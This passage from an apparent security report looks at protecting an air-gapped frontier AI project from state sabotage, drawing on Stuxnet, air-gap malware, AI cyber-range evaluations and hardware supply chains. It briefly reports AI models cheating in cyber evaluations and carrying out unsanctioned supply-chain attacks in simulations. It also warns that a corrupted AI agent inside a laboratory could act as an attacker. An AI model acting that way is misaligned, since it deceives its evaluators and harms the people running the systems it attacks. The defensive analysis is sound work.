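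Isolation fails most directly through undeclared links. Large data centres have a management network, separate from the one that carries the research, which technicians use to restart servers, read their temperatures and install firmware. It connects to small controllers in the servers that work even when the main machine is off, so anyone who gets into it has great power over the site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends putting the management network in the most sensitive category, isolating and monitoring it where possible, and vetting firmware suppliers. An assessor should trace the cables outward from the machines instead of starting with the network diagram, check for radio equipment, and ask who receives the alert when a server or a pump fails at night. An alert that goes to an outside contractor means the site has a connection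 to that contractor.

Maintenance leads to exceptions to the isolation rules. When a training run stops, every hour of downtime is expensive, and the engineer who can fix it may need to connect from another city. Someone might approve a temporary connection that nobody remembers to remove. An assessor can compare the record of faults with the record of exceptions. A site with many serious faults and no recorded exceptions may be very disciplined, but more likely its staff are not recording them. Each recorded exception should have a named approver and an end date, and the assessor should physically check that the connection has been removed.

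People make extra copies for convenience. The talk *Security* mentions copies on researchers' own machines, where no cap on an enclave could protect them. Training also saves copies, known as checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation advises treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strong controls on access and integrity. The assessor would want a list of every copy and its location, and would search for large files that are not on the list. To make corruption detectable, the laboratory should also have recorded a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint when it was made, so that the assessor can recompute a few and check that they still match.

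The SL5 draft allows authorised disks for transfers too large for the cap, and a single disk can carry in an afternoon what the 100-kilobit line would take years to send. The cap is therefore only as effective as the register of those disks. An assessor would count the disks, confirm that they are encrypted and check whether two people must, in practice, be present when someone fills one.

The assessor should test the cap too. The SL5 draft builds on official American controls that already require exfiltration tests, in which a friendly team tries to get data out. A useful test would send a large dummy file by every available route at once, since ten lines capped at 100 kilobits each add up to a megabit. For incoming data, the assessor could slip harmless marked samples into the supply and count how many the screening catches. This gives a detection rate, at least for the kinds of sample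 used, which is far more informative than a statement that the laboratory screens its data.

When a network was isolated matters as much as its equipment. An assessor needs to know when it was last connected to the outside, which machines and files date from before then, and whether the laboratory rebuilt its systems from trusted copies or only disconnected them, leaving in place any footholds attackers had already gained.

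There is no settled checklist for this yet. Like the SL5 draft, the *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, is preliminary, and its recommendations are basic. Under the SL5 draft, a laboratory's own security chief certifies its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside observer, such as a foreign intelligence analyst, will usually have to rely on indirect signs. For example, a project whose researchers work from home, or whose protected model also serves customers over the internet, does not have the isolated network that the SL5 draft describes.

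## Checking isolation against the record

The few public cases of states attacking isolated networks show that an air gap does not always prevent a cyberattack. However, only one well-documented operation crossed an air gap and broke equipment, and experts still disagree about whether it slowed the victim down.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Natanz is an Iranian plant that enriches uranium with thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. Its control systems had no internet connection, but malicious software called Stuxnet still got into them. Researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly built it together, according to a Reuters report carried by The Star, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015).

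Nobody has publicly established how Stuxnet got into the Natanz enrichment plant. The leading account is *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment for the Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks nuclear programmes. Albright and his colleagues reason that the software must have travelled on a removable drive from an infected computer, and that plant staff may have carried it in unknowingly.

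Once inside, Stuxnet took over the equipment that controlled the speed of the centrifuge motors. It was designed to run the machines far too fast for 15 minutes, wait about 27 days, slow them down for 50 minutes, and then repeat the cycle. It also turned off the warnings that would have alerted operators. Iran's centrifuges broke often anyway, so a few more failures each month would not have pointed to sabotage.

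The attackers needed years and very good intelligence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, that secretly closed valves on some centrifuges. That was about two years before the damage Stuxnet is known for, and the attackers must have started work earlier still. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, a technical study by a German specialist in industrial control systems, describes a radical change of tactics between the two versions, from a complex attack on the centrifuges' internal pressure to a simpler one on their speed. The attackers also seem to have known which motor controls the plant used, which Iran had not disclosed to international inspectors.

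The estimate of 1,000 lost centrifuges comes from those inspectors' quarterly counts. In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges, arranged in groups of 164 called cascades. In one section of 18 cascades, 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. From these and other figures, Albright and colleagues inferred that Iran had replaced about 1,000 broken machines, more than a tenth of the total. Officials familiar with the inspections told them that up to 10 per cent of the machines, or about 870, could fail in an ordinary year. Natanz therefore seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would normally lose in a whole year.

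The link between those losses and Stuxnet is circumstantial but fairly strong. The normal motor speed written into the software matches that of Iran's centrifuges almost exactly, and President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of them. Albright and colleagues thought bad manufacturing was a possible cause, but it would not explain why the machines in that section ran for so long before failing. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet looked for.

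### Whether Iran's enrichment slowed

Estimates of how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ. *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, reports US officials' claim that the attack set Iran's suspected weapons programme back by 18 months to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security described a much smaller effect in a draft report quoted in Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). It said Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz during 2010 and helped slow the plant's expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

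The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, is more sceptical. He thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a while. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence that Stuxnet had any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive", and argues that in hindsight the attack may even have benefited Iran.

These writers disagree partly because they measure different things. Albright's institute counts broken machines and slower expansion, while the sceptics emphasise the plant's output. Production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges seem to have failed, and stayed higher afterwards. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

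A growing stockpile does not prove that there was no delay, since it might have grown faster without the attack. Albright and colleagues point out that the plant was producing far less than its centrifuges were designed to produce. But the direct loss was probably small. If 1,000 of the 8,692 machines had stood idle for six months, and all the machines were equally productive, the loss would have been:

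1,000 ÷ 8,692 × 6 months = about 0.7 months of the plant's full output

A delay of 18 months or more would therefore have to come mostly from indirect effects, and there were some. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) says Iran switched off many more centrifuges than Stuxnet destroyed. Enrichment also stopped for a time in November 2010, and Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised Stuxnet as a possible cause but could not confirm it. But Daily Alert's summary of press reporting describes Iranian scientists containing the damage and bringing in hundreds of replacement machines despite sanctions. This evidence best fits the institute's narrower claim that Iran expanded more slowly for part of 2010 but kept accumulating uranium, which is well short of a six-month stoppage.

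Stuxnet's timing may have mattered as much as the damage it did. Firstpost quotes Barzashka as arguing that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade uranium, but that Iran was not on the brink of doing so in 2009 or 2010. A state that fears a rival's AI project faces the same problem, since it cannot easily hold back an operation like Stuxnet until a delay would be most useful.

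The comparison with AI is also limited because centrifuges have a physical weakness that AI chips lack. When Natanz suffered a blackout in 2021, David Albright told The Intercept (2021) that a sudden loss of power, including backup power, would destroy some centrifuges because they have to slow down gradually. AI chips have no rotors, so an attacker who wanted to do lasting damage in a data centre would have to find another weak point or corrupt the work itself.

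### The attempt against North Korea

The United States reportedly tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme at about the same time, and failed. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Stuxnet's developers wrote a related virus that would activate on machines with Korean-language settings. One of them, a former senior intelligence official, said American agents could not reach the core machines that ran the weapons programme because of North Korea's secrecy and the extreme isolation of its communications.

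The North Korean case is the best evidence in the public record that isolation can work. North Korea and Iran had similar centrifuges and probably used the same Siemens control software, and experts told Reuters that Stuxnet would have needed little change. The attackers therefore had a weapon that would probably have worked, but lacked a way to deliver it. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said "you still need to get it in". Isolation reduced the expected delay from sabotage by lowering the chance of access, while the chance of the weapon having an effect once inside was probably much the same as in Iran.

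Attackers may have got through the outer layer of North Korea's isolation. An analyst at the security company Kaspersky told Reuters that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer in the country in March or April 2010, though he was relying on what his contacts had told him. If he was right, the attackers got into North Korea but not into the machines they needed to reach. An AI laboratory with separate enclaves inside a larger isolated network hopes that an attacker who gets into the network will likewise fail to reach the enclaves.

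The evidence has obvious weaknesses. All the sources for the operation were anonymous, one had only heard about it, and the National Security Agency declined to comment. The effect of isolation is also impossible to separate from that of secrecy, because the attackers may have known too little about the target to plan a route in.

A frontier AI project could not isolate itself as thoroughly as North Korea did. North Koreans needed police permission to own a computer, and the country had one main internet connection, through China. Even an air-gapped AI laboratory employs people who live in an open, or at least connected, society. Albright thought the Americans had probably tried to reach North Korea through technology suppliers in Iran, Pakistan or China. A large AI project would have many more suppliers that saboteurs could try.

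### The 2008 breach of American military networks

In 2008, malicious software spread through the US military's classified systems, which are isolated from the public internet, even though the US has more experience in cyber operations than any other country. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2010 that it began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and he blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Wired reported the same year that some of those involved in the clean-up doubted that explanation.

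Lynn describes a foothold for theft and mentions no sabotage, but Wired reported that the clean-up took almost 14 months. The military kept operating during that time, so this was not a 14-month delay, but it shows how much work an intrusion can cause without breaking anything. A laboratory that found such software beside its training cluster might have to stop important runs until it knew which machines it could trust.

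The American case may be a better guide for AI projects than the Iranian one. Natanz was a single enrichment plant, whereas the US military's networks served many people in many places, any of whom could plug in an infected drive. The research network in the SL5 draft can also span several offices and data centres, although only vetted staff may use it.

| Case | Preparation | Way in | Effect | Delay |
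|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, about 2007 to 2010 | At least two years before the main damage | Probably a removable drive, perhaps carried by unwitting staff | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Disputed, from none to two years |
| North Korea, about 2010 | Not public, but the attackers could build on Stuxnet | Probably through suppliers | None on the core machines | None |
| US military networks, 2008 | Not public | Flash drive | Foothold on classified systems, no known sabotage | No known stoppage, but a clean-up of almost 14 months |

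### Tools built to cross an air gap

Security companies have found other software designed to attack isolated networks, nearly all of it for spying. In 2021, ESET, a Slovak security company, reviewed 17 such toolkits that had come to light over about 15 years, four of them in the first half of 2020. According to SecurityWeek, ESET included only toolkits whose parts worked together to create a hidden channel between an isolated network and the attacker, which excluded ordinary malware that reached an isolated machine by chance.

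All 17 tools used USB drives and targeted Windows computers. According to ESET's research blog, WeLiveSecurity (2021), they all came from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-resourced groups that often work for governments. Researchers have proposed many other, more exotic ways to cross an air gap, but ESET had never seen one used in a publicly disclosed attack.

Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* quotes ESET's finding that all the tools were meant for spying. A spying tool can also do damage, as Stuxnet showed by both collecting information and breaking centrifuges. But Stuxnet is almost the only publicly known tool to have crossed an air gap to destroy equipment.

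Sabotage may be rare partly because it is harder than spying. A spying tool only has to find files and get them out, and its operators can use whatever it brings back. A sabotage tool has to change a particular process in a particular way, often without further instructions, and stay unnoticed until it has done enough harm. But states may also have held back because they feared retaliation or did not want to reveal what they could do. If so, they would attempt more against a project that they thought threatened their survival than they have attempted so far.

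The practical lesson for a laboratory is to control removable drives very strictly, which would block the one route that all 17 tools used. The SL5 draft still allows authorised disks for large transfers, so it would narrow this route without closing it. AI clusters mostly run Linux, so the known tools, which concentrate on Windows, would not work on them unchanged. But attackers wrote those tools for the computers their targets used and could presumably write others for Linux.

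### The missing cases

Nobody can calculate from this record how often an air gap works. The public rarely hears about failed attacks, because the attacker has no reason to announce them and the target may never have noticed. The North Korean case is known only because people talked to a reporter. The record also omits successful attacks that nobody discovered.

Evidence of an attack is also hard to find on an isolated network. Security companies learn about new threats largely from software on their customers' connected machines, and an isolated machine normally sends them nothing. The earlier version of Stuxnet was active by late 2007, but the security company Symantec described it publicly only in 2013. By then researchers had spent more than two years studying the later version, and they might never have looked for the earlier one if the later one had not been discovered.

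The missing cases could greatly change the estimated success rate of sabotage. Suppose the public record contained one success and one failure, suggesting a rate of 50 per cent. The true rate would be 10 per cent if eight more failures had gone unreported, or 90 per cent if eight more successes had gone undiscovered.

The record supports some firmer conclusions, because a single case can show that something is possible. A capable state can get destructive software into an isolated site and keep it hidden for months, but it can also fail to do so with a weapon that has already worked elsewhere. No public case shows a state using software alone to stop an isolated national project for six months.

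### AI attackers on test ranges

All these cases predate AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that contain deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

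Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

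A later version of the same model did better. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. With only ten attempts each, chance could account for some of the difference. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 31 to 83 per cent for six successes and 11 to 60 per cent for three.

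A second range, "Cooling Tower", gave the clearer sign of progress. It includes industrial control systems, which run physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the range. It got stuck in the part that represents ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. The result matters for AI projects because similar control systems run the power and cooling in data centres.

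The ranges are much easier to attack than a well-protected laboratory. They are small, have no active defenders or defensive software, and do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. AISI says it therefore cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent succeeded completely on two other simulated networks when nobody opposed it. One of these networks had about 20 machines and weaknesses such as default passwords.

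AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. But by October, AISI (2026) had listed no result from a defended range on its blog. In July it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to treat exact scores with caution.

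The trend appears to have continued. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through something it obtains from others, such as a software package. Such attacks are more relevant to an isolated project than most hacking, because the project still has to bring these things in. However, the finding does not show that the model could get a harmful package past a laboratory's checks, only how often it attacks in simulations.

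### Why an AI attacker still has to get in

Every attempt on AISI's ranges begins after the attacker has gained access to the network. The results therefore help estimate the chance of effect given access in the formula for expected delay, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of access, which is the term that isolation mainly affects.

In the earlier example, an attacker had a 0.1 chance of gaining access to the hardened project and a 0.3 chance of having an effect given access. If better AI doubled only the chance of effect, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 3 to 6 per cent. For the unhardened project, where the chances were 0.6 and 0.5, it would rise from 30 to 60 per cent. The hardened project would still be a poor target unless AI also improved the attacker's access.

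Finding flaws faster helps an attacker most when they can reach the flawed machine. On a connected network, an AI agent can send something, see how the system responds and try again thousands of times. An air gap prevents this, so the attacker may know of a serious flaw in the laboratory's servers and still be unable to send anything to them. If the attacker does get software inside, it may have to act without help from the model that wrote it, because the model runs on computers outside.

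AI can still help the attacker before the software goes in. A state can buy the same commercial equipment as the laboratory and have AI agents search it for flaws. The agents can also study suppliers and write software that needs no further instructions. This could shorten the years of preparation that Stuxnet required and let a state try more routes at once. If AI also doubled the chance of access to the hardened project, the overall chance of success would be 12 per cent, four times the original figure.

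Isolation can also fail by accident. In 2026, some test environments that their operators believed to be isolated turned out to be connected. An AI agent that tries every possible route may find such a connection before the operators do. In one of RAND's tests, an AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in an earlier attack. A later attacker could gain the same advantage if an isolated network is only partly cleaned up after an attack.

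Unlike Natanz, an isolated AI laboratory also has thousands of chips that can run a capable model, and probably has AI agents already working inside its network. This may favour the attacker, who would no longer need a connection to an outside model after corrupting one of those agents or running a smaller model on the laboratory's chips. Neither the historical cases nor AISI's ranges test this possibility, so it is hard to say how likely it is. A laboratory still has to watch its AI agents as well as its staff.

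### How the same tools help defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. AISI had several frontier models examine a test copy of its own research platform, and all of them found problems worth fixing. But a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, so a laboratory with only that kind of monitoring might miss an AI intruder. The British government has also begun testing frontier models in its cyber defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

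A laboratory has advantages over an attacker. It has its own source code and network plans, can search every machine openly, and can repair what it finds, while the attacker has to work from partial knowledge and stay hidden. Lindsay drew a similar conclusion from Stuxnet, arguing that such weapons are complex to build, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people generally think.

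Isolation slows repairs because every update has to pass the laboratory's checks before installation. As AI speeds up the discovery of flaws, more flaws will become known while an isolated network is still running the old software. An ESET researcher warned that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits. A laboratory can reduce this problem by running a capable model inside the network to look for flaws, but it still has to test each repair and may have to interrupt a training run to install it.

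How well a project can defend itself depends heavily on whether it or its attacker has the better model. AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. A project that relies on open models could therefore face a rival with a stronger model for several months, during which it would depend more heavily on its air gap and on careful checks of whatever crosses it.

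## Securing chips, suppliers, power and cooling

An isolated project runs on machines that other companies designed, built and delivered, and draws electricity and cooling from systems outside its network. An attacker could hide harmful code or components in the machines before they arrive, or cut the power or cooling without crossing the air gap. Buying domestic hardware somewhat reduces the risk of tampering but does little to prevent a loss of power or cooling.

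### What domestic hardware can and cannot prevent

A chip from a rival state's supplier might contain a function that its designers hid there. Somebody could also tamper with its firmware at the factory or on the way to the data centre. Later, the supplier could withhold updates and leave the buyer running chips with publicly known flaws. Some vendors can disable their equipment remotely, and an air gap blocks that command, but not a hidden function that activates on a set date or when the chip runs a particular kind of workload.

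A government has much more control over a domestic manufacturer. It can inspect the factory, vet the engineers and order the company to keep supplying updates. But a domestic chip usually depends on foreign suppliers further up the supply chain. Making one requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project* that these machines are so complex that a full-time ASML team has to keep them running. A factory that relies on such a team has to admit foreign engineers for as long as it operates.

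Huawei's Ascend 910C was China's leading domestic AI chip in 2025. When the research firm TechInsights took several apart that year, it found processors made by Taiwan's TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. Although the design was Chinese, an agency with access to any of those three suppliers might have been able to compromise the chips.

A rival can also penetrate a domestic manufacturer through its staff or its computers. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses all its other protections. The manufacturer also holds the keys that sign its firmware, so anyone who stole them could produce harmful updates that every chip would accept as genuine. If a state makes all its AI developers buy from one national supplier, a single intrusion there could affect all of them.

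A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the finished parts. Neither the United States nor China is close to doing this for AI chips. Domestic hardware makes an attack through suppliers harder and leaves fewer companies to watch, but without full control, a top-priority operation could still succeed.

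### What the SL5 draft asks of AI chips

An AI chip takes its instructions from its server's main processor, called the host. An attacker who controls the host can often read or change what the chip is working on. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips in a weight enclave to have their own protections against such an attacker.

The design starts with a root of trust, a protected part of the chip that holds a secret identity key from the factory. When the chip starts up, this part checks the firmware and can then send other machines a signed statement of which firmware is running, so they can verify the chip before giving it sensitive data. Chips that work together on a training run must verify each other in the same way, without relying on the host.

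The chip also has to control access to its own memory. When encrypted data arrives, the chip shuts the host out of that part of its memory before decrypting the data, and it encrypts the results before letting the host back in. Data travelling between chips is also encrypted, so somebody who taps a cable cannot read it.

Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and the memory, because data must be unencrypted there while the chip works on it. A chip that detects tampering may erase its sensitive data to keep it from a thief, but a saboteur who could trigger false alarms on many chips might interrupt a training run.

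Current commercial chips do not meet these demands. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host's processor rather than on the AI chip itself. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection may get past both. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a defense against attacks that combine approved operations to leak data. In this design, the chip's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. A laboratory could instead combine operations into larger blocks and verify each block in advance. This would not require the manufacturer's cooperation, but it might be more complex to run.

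Manufacturers need years to add such features, because they must settle them before a chip goes into production. A laboratory that asks for them after a chip is released must wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Most of these features prevent theft or corruption. They do little against an outage, since a chip could have perfect encryption and still contain a fault that stops it on a chosen day.

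### Checking suppliers and deliveries

The SL5 draft also requires a laboratory to list its suppliers, rank them by how critical they are and keep assessing them. Subcontractors several steps down the chain must be bound by the same security rules. Where possible, the laboratory should have more than one supplier for each critical part, but this is hard for AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the small number of vendors weakens buyers' bargaining power, presumably including their power to demand better security.

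The value of testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery depends on how many chips the attacker has altered. For a large delivery, the chance that the sample contains at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of chips the attacker has altered and n is the number tested. If a laboratory tests 300 chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is about 95 per cent when one chip in 100 is altered, 26 per cent when one in 1,000 is, and 3 per cent when one in 10,000 is.

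Testing a sample of chips is more useful against an attacker who wants to stop a whole cluster, because that usually means altering many chips. An attacker who only wants to steal a key may need to alter very few. A function hidden in the original design would be in every chip, so any sample would include it, but the test would still have to detect it. The acceptance tests in the SL5 draft check that the security features work, for example that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, so a chip with a delayed fault could pass all of them.

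Thiergart and colleagues also propose inspecting critical hardware with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. These methods can reveal a counterfeit or an added component, but are much less likely to detect a small change among the billions of transistors in a modern processor.

Simpler hardware is easier to check. A laboratory could guard the boundary of its network with minimal, purpose-built parts like those in RAND's design for sealed inference centres. It could not easily replace its AI chips with simpler ones, because training large models requires complex chips.

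### Where China and the United States stand

China is trying to replace foreign AI chips quickly. In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The order did not cover data centres without state funding, and 80,000 Hours still described the industry in late 2026 as running on American chips.

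Chinese firms have also used subsidiaries and shell companies to obtain chips from TSMC despite American export controls, according to Harris and Harris. Such chips are a particular security problem because they pass through more hands, and a buyer who should not have them can hardly ask the manufacturer to confirm that they are genuine.

Switching to domestic chips gives China less computing power per chip and per unit of electricity. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with an Nvidia system of 72 chips. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power but used roughly four times the electricity, and each of its chips did about a third as much work as one of Nvidia's. Limited production is a bigger problem. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projected in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would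 provide about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

The United States designs the best AI chips but makes most of them abroad. Harris and Harris estimated in April 2025 that TSMC's factory in Arizona could make processors for about 11.5 million Nvidia H100 chips a year if it did nothing else, though it was mostly making iPhone chips. The weak point was packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, because almost all of TSMC's capacity for it was in Taiwan. An American packaging plant due in 2028 would provide only about 10 per cent of the capacity TSMC was planning for that year.

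American servers also depend on Taiwan for the small management controllers that work even when a server is off. Harris and Harris say one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intrusion into these controllers can spread across a whole cluster.

Other parts come from China itself. Large clusters need optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that data can travel through fibre. Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's supply, according to *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* puts their share of manufacturing capacity lower, at about 56 per cent. On either figure, an American developer would struggle to avoid Chinese transceivers.

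In August 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese data centre equipment. Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?* relays a Reuters report that officials feared data theft, malware and disruption. The proposed ban would not remove equipment already in use. Microsoft lobbied against it, and an industry group said it could halt data centre construction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*.

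American power equipment has the same problem. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 per cent of essential grid components, including batteries, control systems and inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current. It adds that digital grid equipment often allows persistent remote access, which an attacker could use to change settings or interrupt service.

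| Part | American project | Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Domestic | Partly domestic, with many American chips still in use |
| AI chip manufacture | Mostly in Taiwan | Partly domestic, with foreign machines and some Taiwanese processors |
| Fast memory | Largely South Korean | South Korean in the Huawei chips that TechInsights examined |
| Optical transceivers | Often Chinese | Domestic supply available |
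| Grid and power equipment | Heavily Chinese | Domestic supply available |

The two countries are therefore vulnerable at different points in their supply chains. China depends more on the United States and its allies for chips, while the United States depends more on China for the equipment that powers and connects them. An American project could have excellent chips and still be easier to stop than a Chinese one.

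### The Gladstone study

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris, is the best-known warning that data centres are easy to disable. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data centre builders. In November 2024 they and former special forces operators toured a data centre that held a large cloud company's AI clusters, and the operators assessed its weaknesses.

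One of these operators thought an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. When Harris and Harris asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, he replied, "A year? Six months at least." They concluded an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months. They also said simple, cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

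This attack is a physical strike, so it is not evidence that software could do the same damage. The repair time is still relevant, because a component with a long waiting list takes just as long to replace if malicious software has wrecked it.

Harris and Harris also warn that operators cannot bring existing data centres up to the highest level of security. Several teams studying the question in 2025 tentatively reached the same conclusion. One reason is that protection against electronic eavesdropping requires more space between the servers and the walls, which changes the layout of the whole site. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

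IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, is more moderate. It describes including security features from the start as simpler and cheaper, but only "sometimes necessary". The warning against adding security later also applies more to theft than to sabotage, because an operator cannot easily move the walls of a finished building but can still buy spare parts, install generators or disconnect the cooling controls from the internet.

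Outsiders can check only part of the Gladstone study. The published version omits the components and methods involved in the attacks and randomises the length of the deleted passages. The repair estimate comes from one unnamed person answering a hypothetical question. According to Harris and Harris, people in the White House received an unredacted copy, but the White House did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

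Perrigo reports two incidents that might support the study. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on a single component of a similar site failed, but would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. However, Harris and Harris supplied both accounts without naming the companies, so the accounts do not independently confirm the study. Harris and Harris also state that Chinese-made transformers have contained backdoor electronics, but in the published text they link only to a news story and give no technical findings.

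The claims about suppliers have better support. IAPS also warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, and considers Chinese-made components especially risky. Idaho National Laboratory reports a similar dependence in the electricity grid. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that replacement parts are scarce and often Chinese. It provides weak evidence of how cheaply an attacker could destroy them, and almost none of whether software alone could do so.

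### Stopping an isolated cluster from outside

A large AI cluster uses as much electricity as a city. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports an estimate of 751 megawatts for Project Rainier, Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana. Most sites of this size rely at least partly on a public grid. The laboratory can disconnect its own network but has no authority over the grid's computers, which a utility company and its suppliers run.

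Cooling can fail even faster than power. Project Rainier uses an estimated 458,000 litres of cooling water. If that is the amount in circulation, and the equipment that removes heat from it stopped while the chips kept running, the water would warm by 20 degrees in about 50 seconds:

458,000 kg × 4,186 joules per kg per degree × 20 degrees ÷ 751,000,000 watts = about 51 seconds

Chips normally shut themselves down before they overheat, so the likely result is an outage rather than a ruined cluster. But staff would have very little time to prevent the outage.

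Power, cooling and fire-safety systems can stop the research even if they have no link to the research network. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the pumps, valves and switches, and Harris and Harris consider them an underappreciated route for attack. The companies that maintain the cooling plant and supply the backup batteries may connect to them remotely. A fire alarm can also halt a data hall if it cuts the power or releases gas, which may be why the special forces operators asked who had made the fire alarms.

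A power cut alone would not delay a project for long. In December 2015, attackers used software to cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but operators restored it within about six hours. An AI laboratory would lose the work since its last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. To delay the project by months, an attacker would have to repeat the outage many times, and the utility would be looking for the intruder after the first one.

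A six-month delay would probably require software that destroys equipment, which is possible in principle. In 2007 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator with remote commands, in a test known as Aurora. They had full access to one machine, whereas an attacker would have to get into a defended site and damage enough machines to shut it down. There is no public case of this happening at a data centre.

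Long replacement times make destructive attacks more serious. Idaho National Laboratory says the United States cannot manufacture its own extra-high-voltage transformers, and Harris and Harris found that many critical data centre parts had waiting lists of several years. The two expect China to divert such parts to its own data centres and blame ordinary supply problems. If so, China could prolong the damage from a cyberattack by delaying replacements.

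The SL5 draft gives limited help with securing power and cooling. It requires filtered power inside protected areas, but mainly to stop eavesdroppers from getting information from the power line. It does not settle how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression between sites that share them. It also requires each weight enclave to fit inside one facility, so a large training run will normally depend on one site's power and cooling.

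### What on-site power, spares and separate controls change

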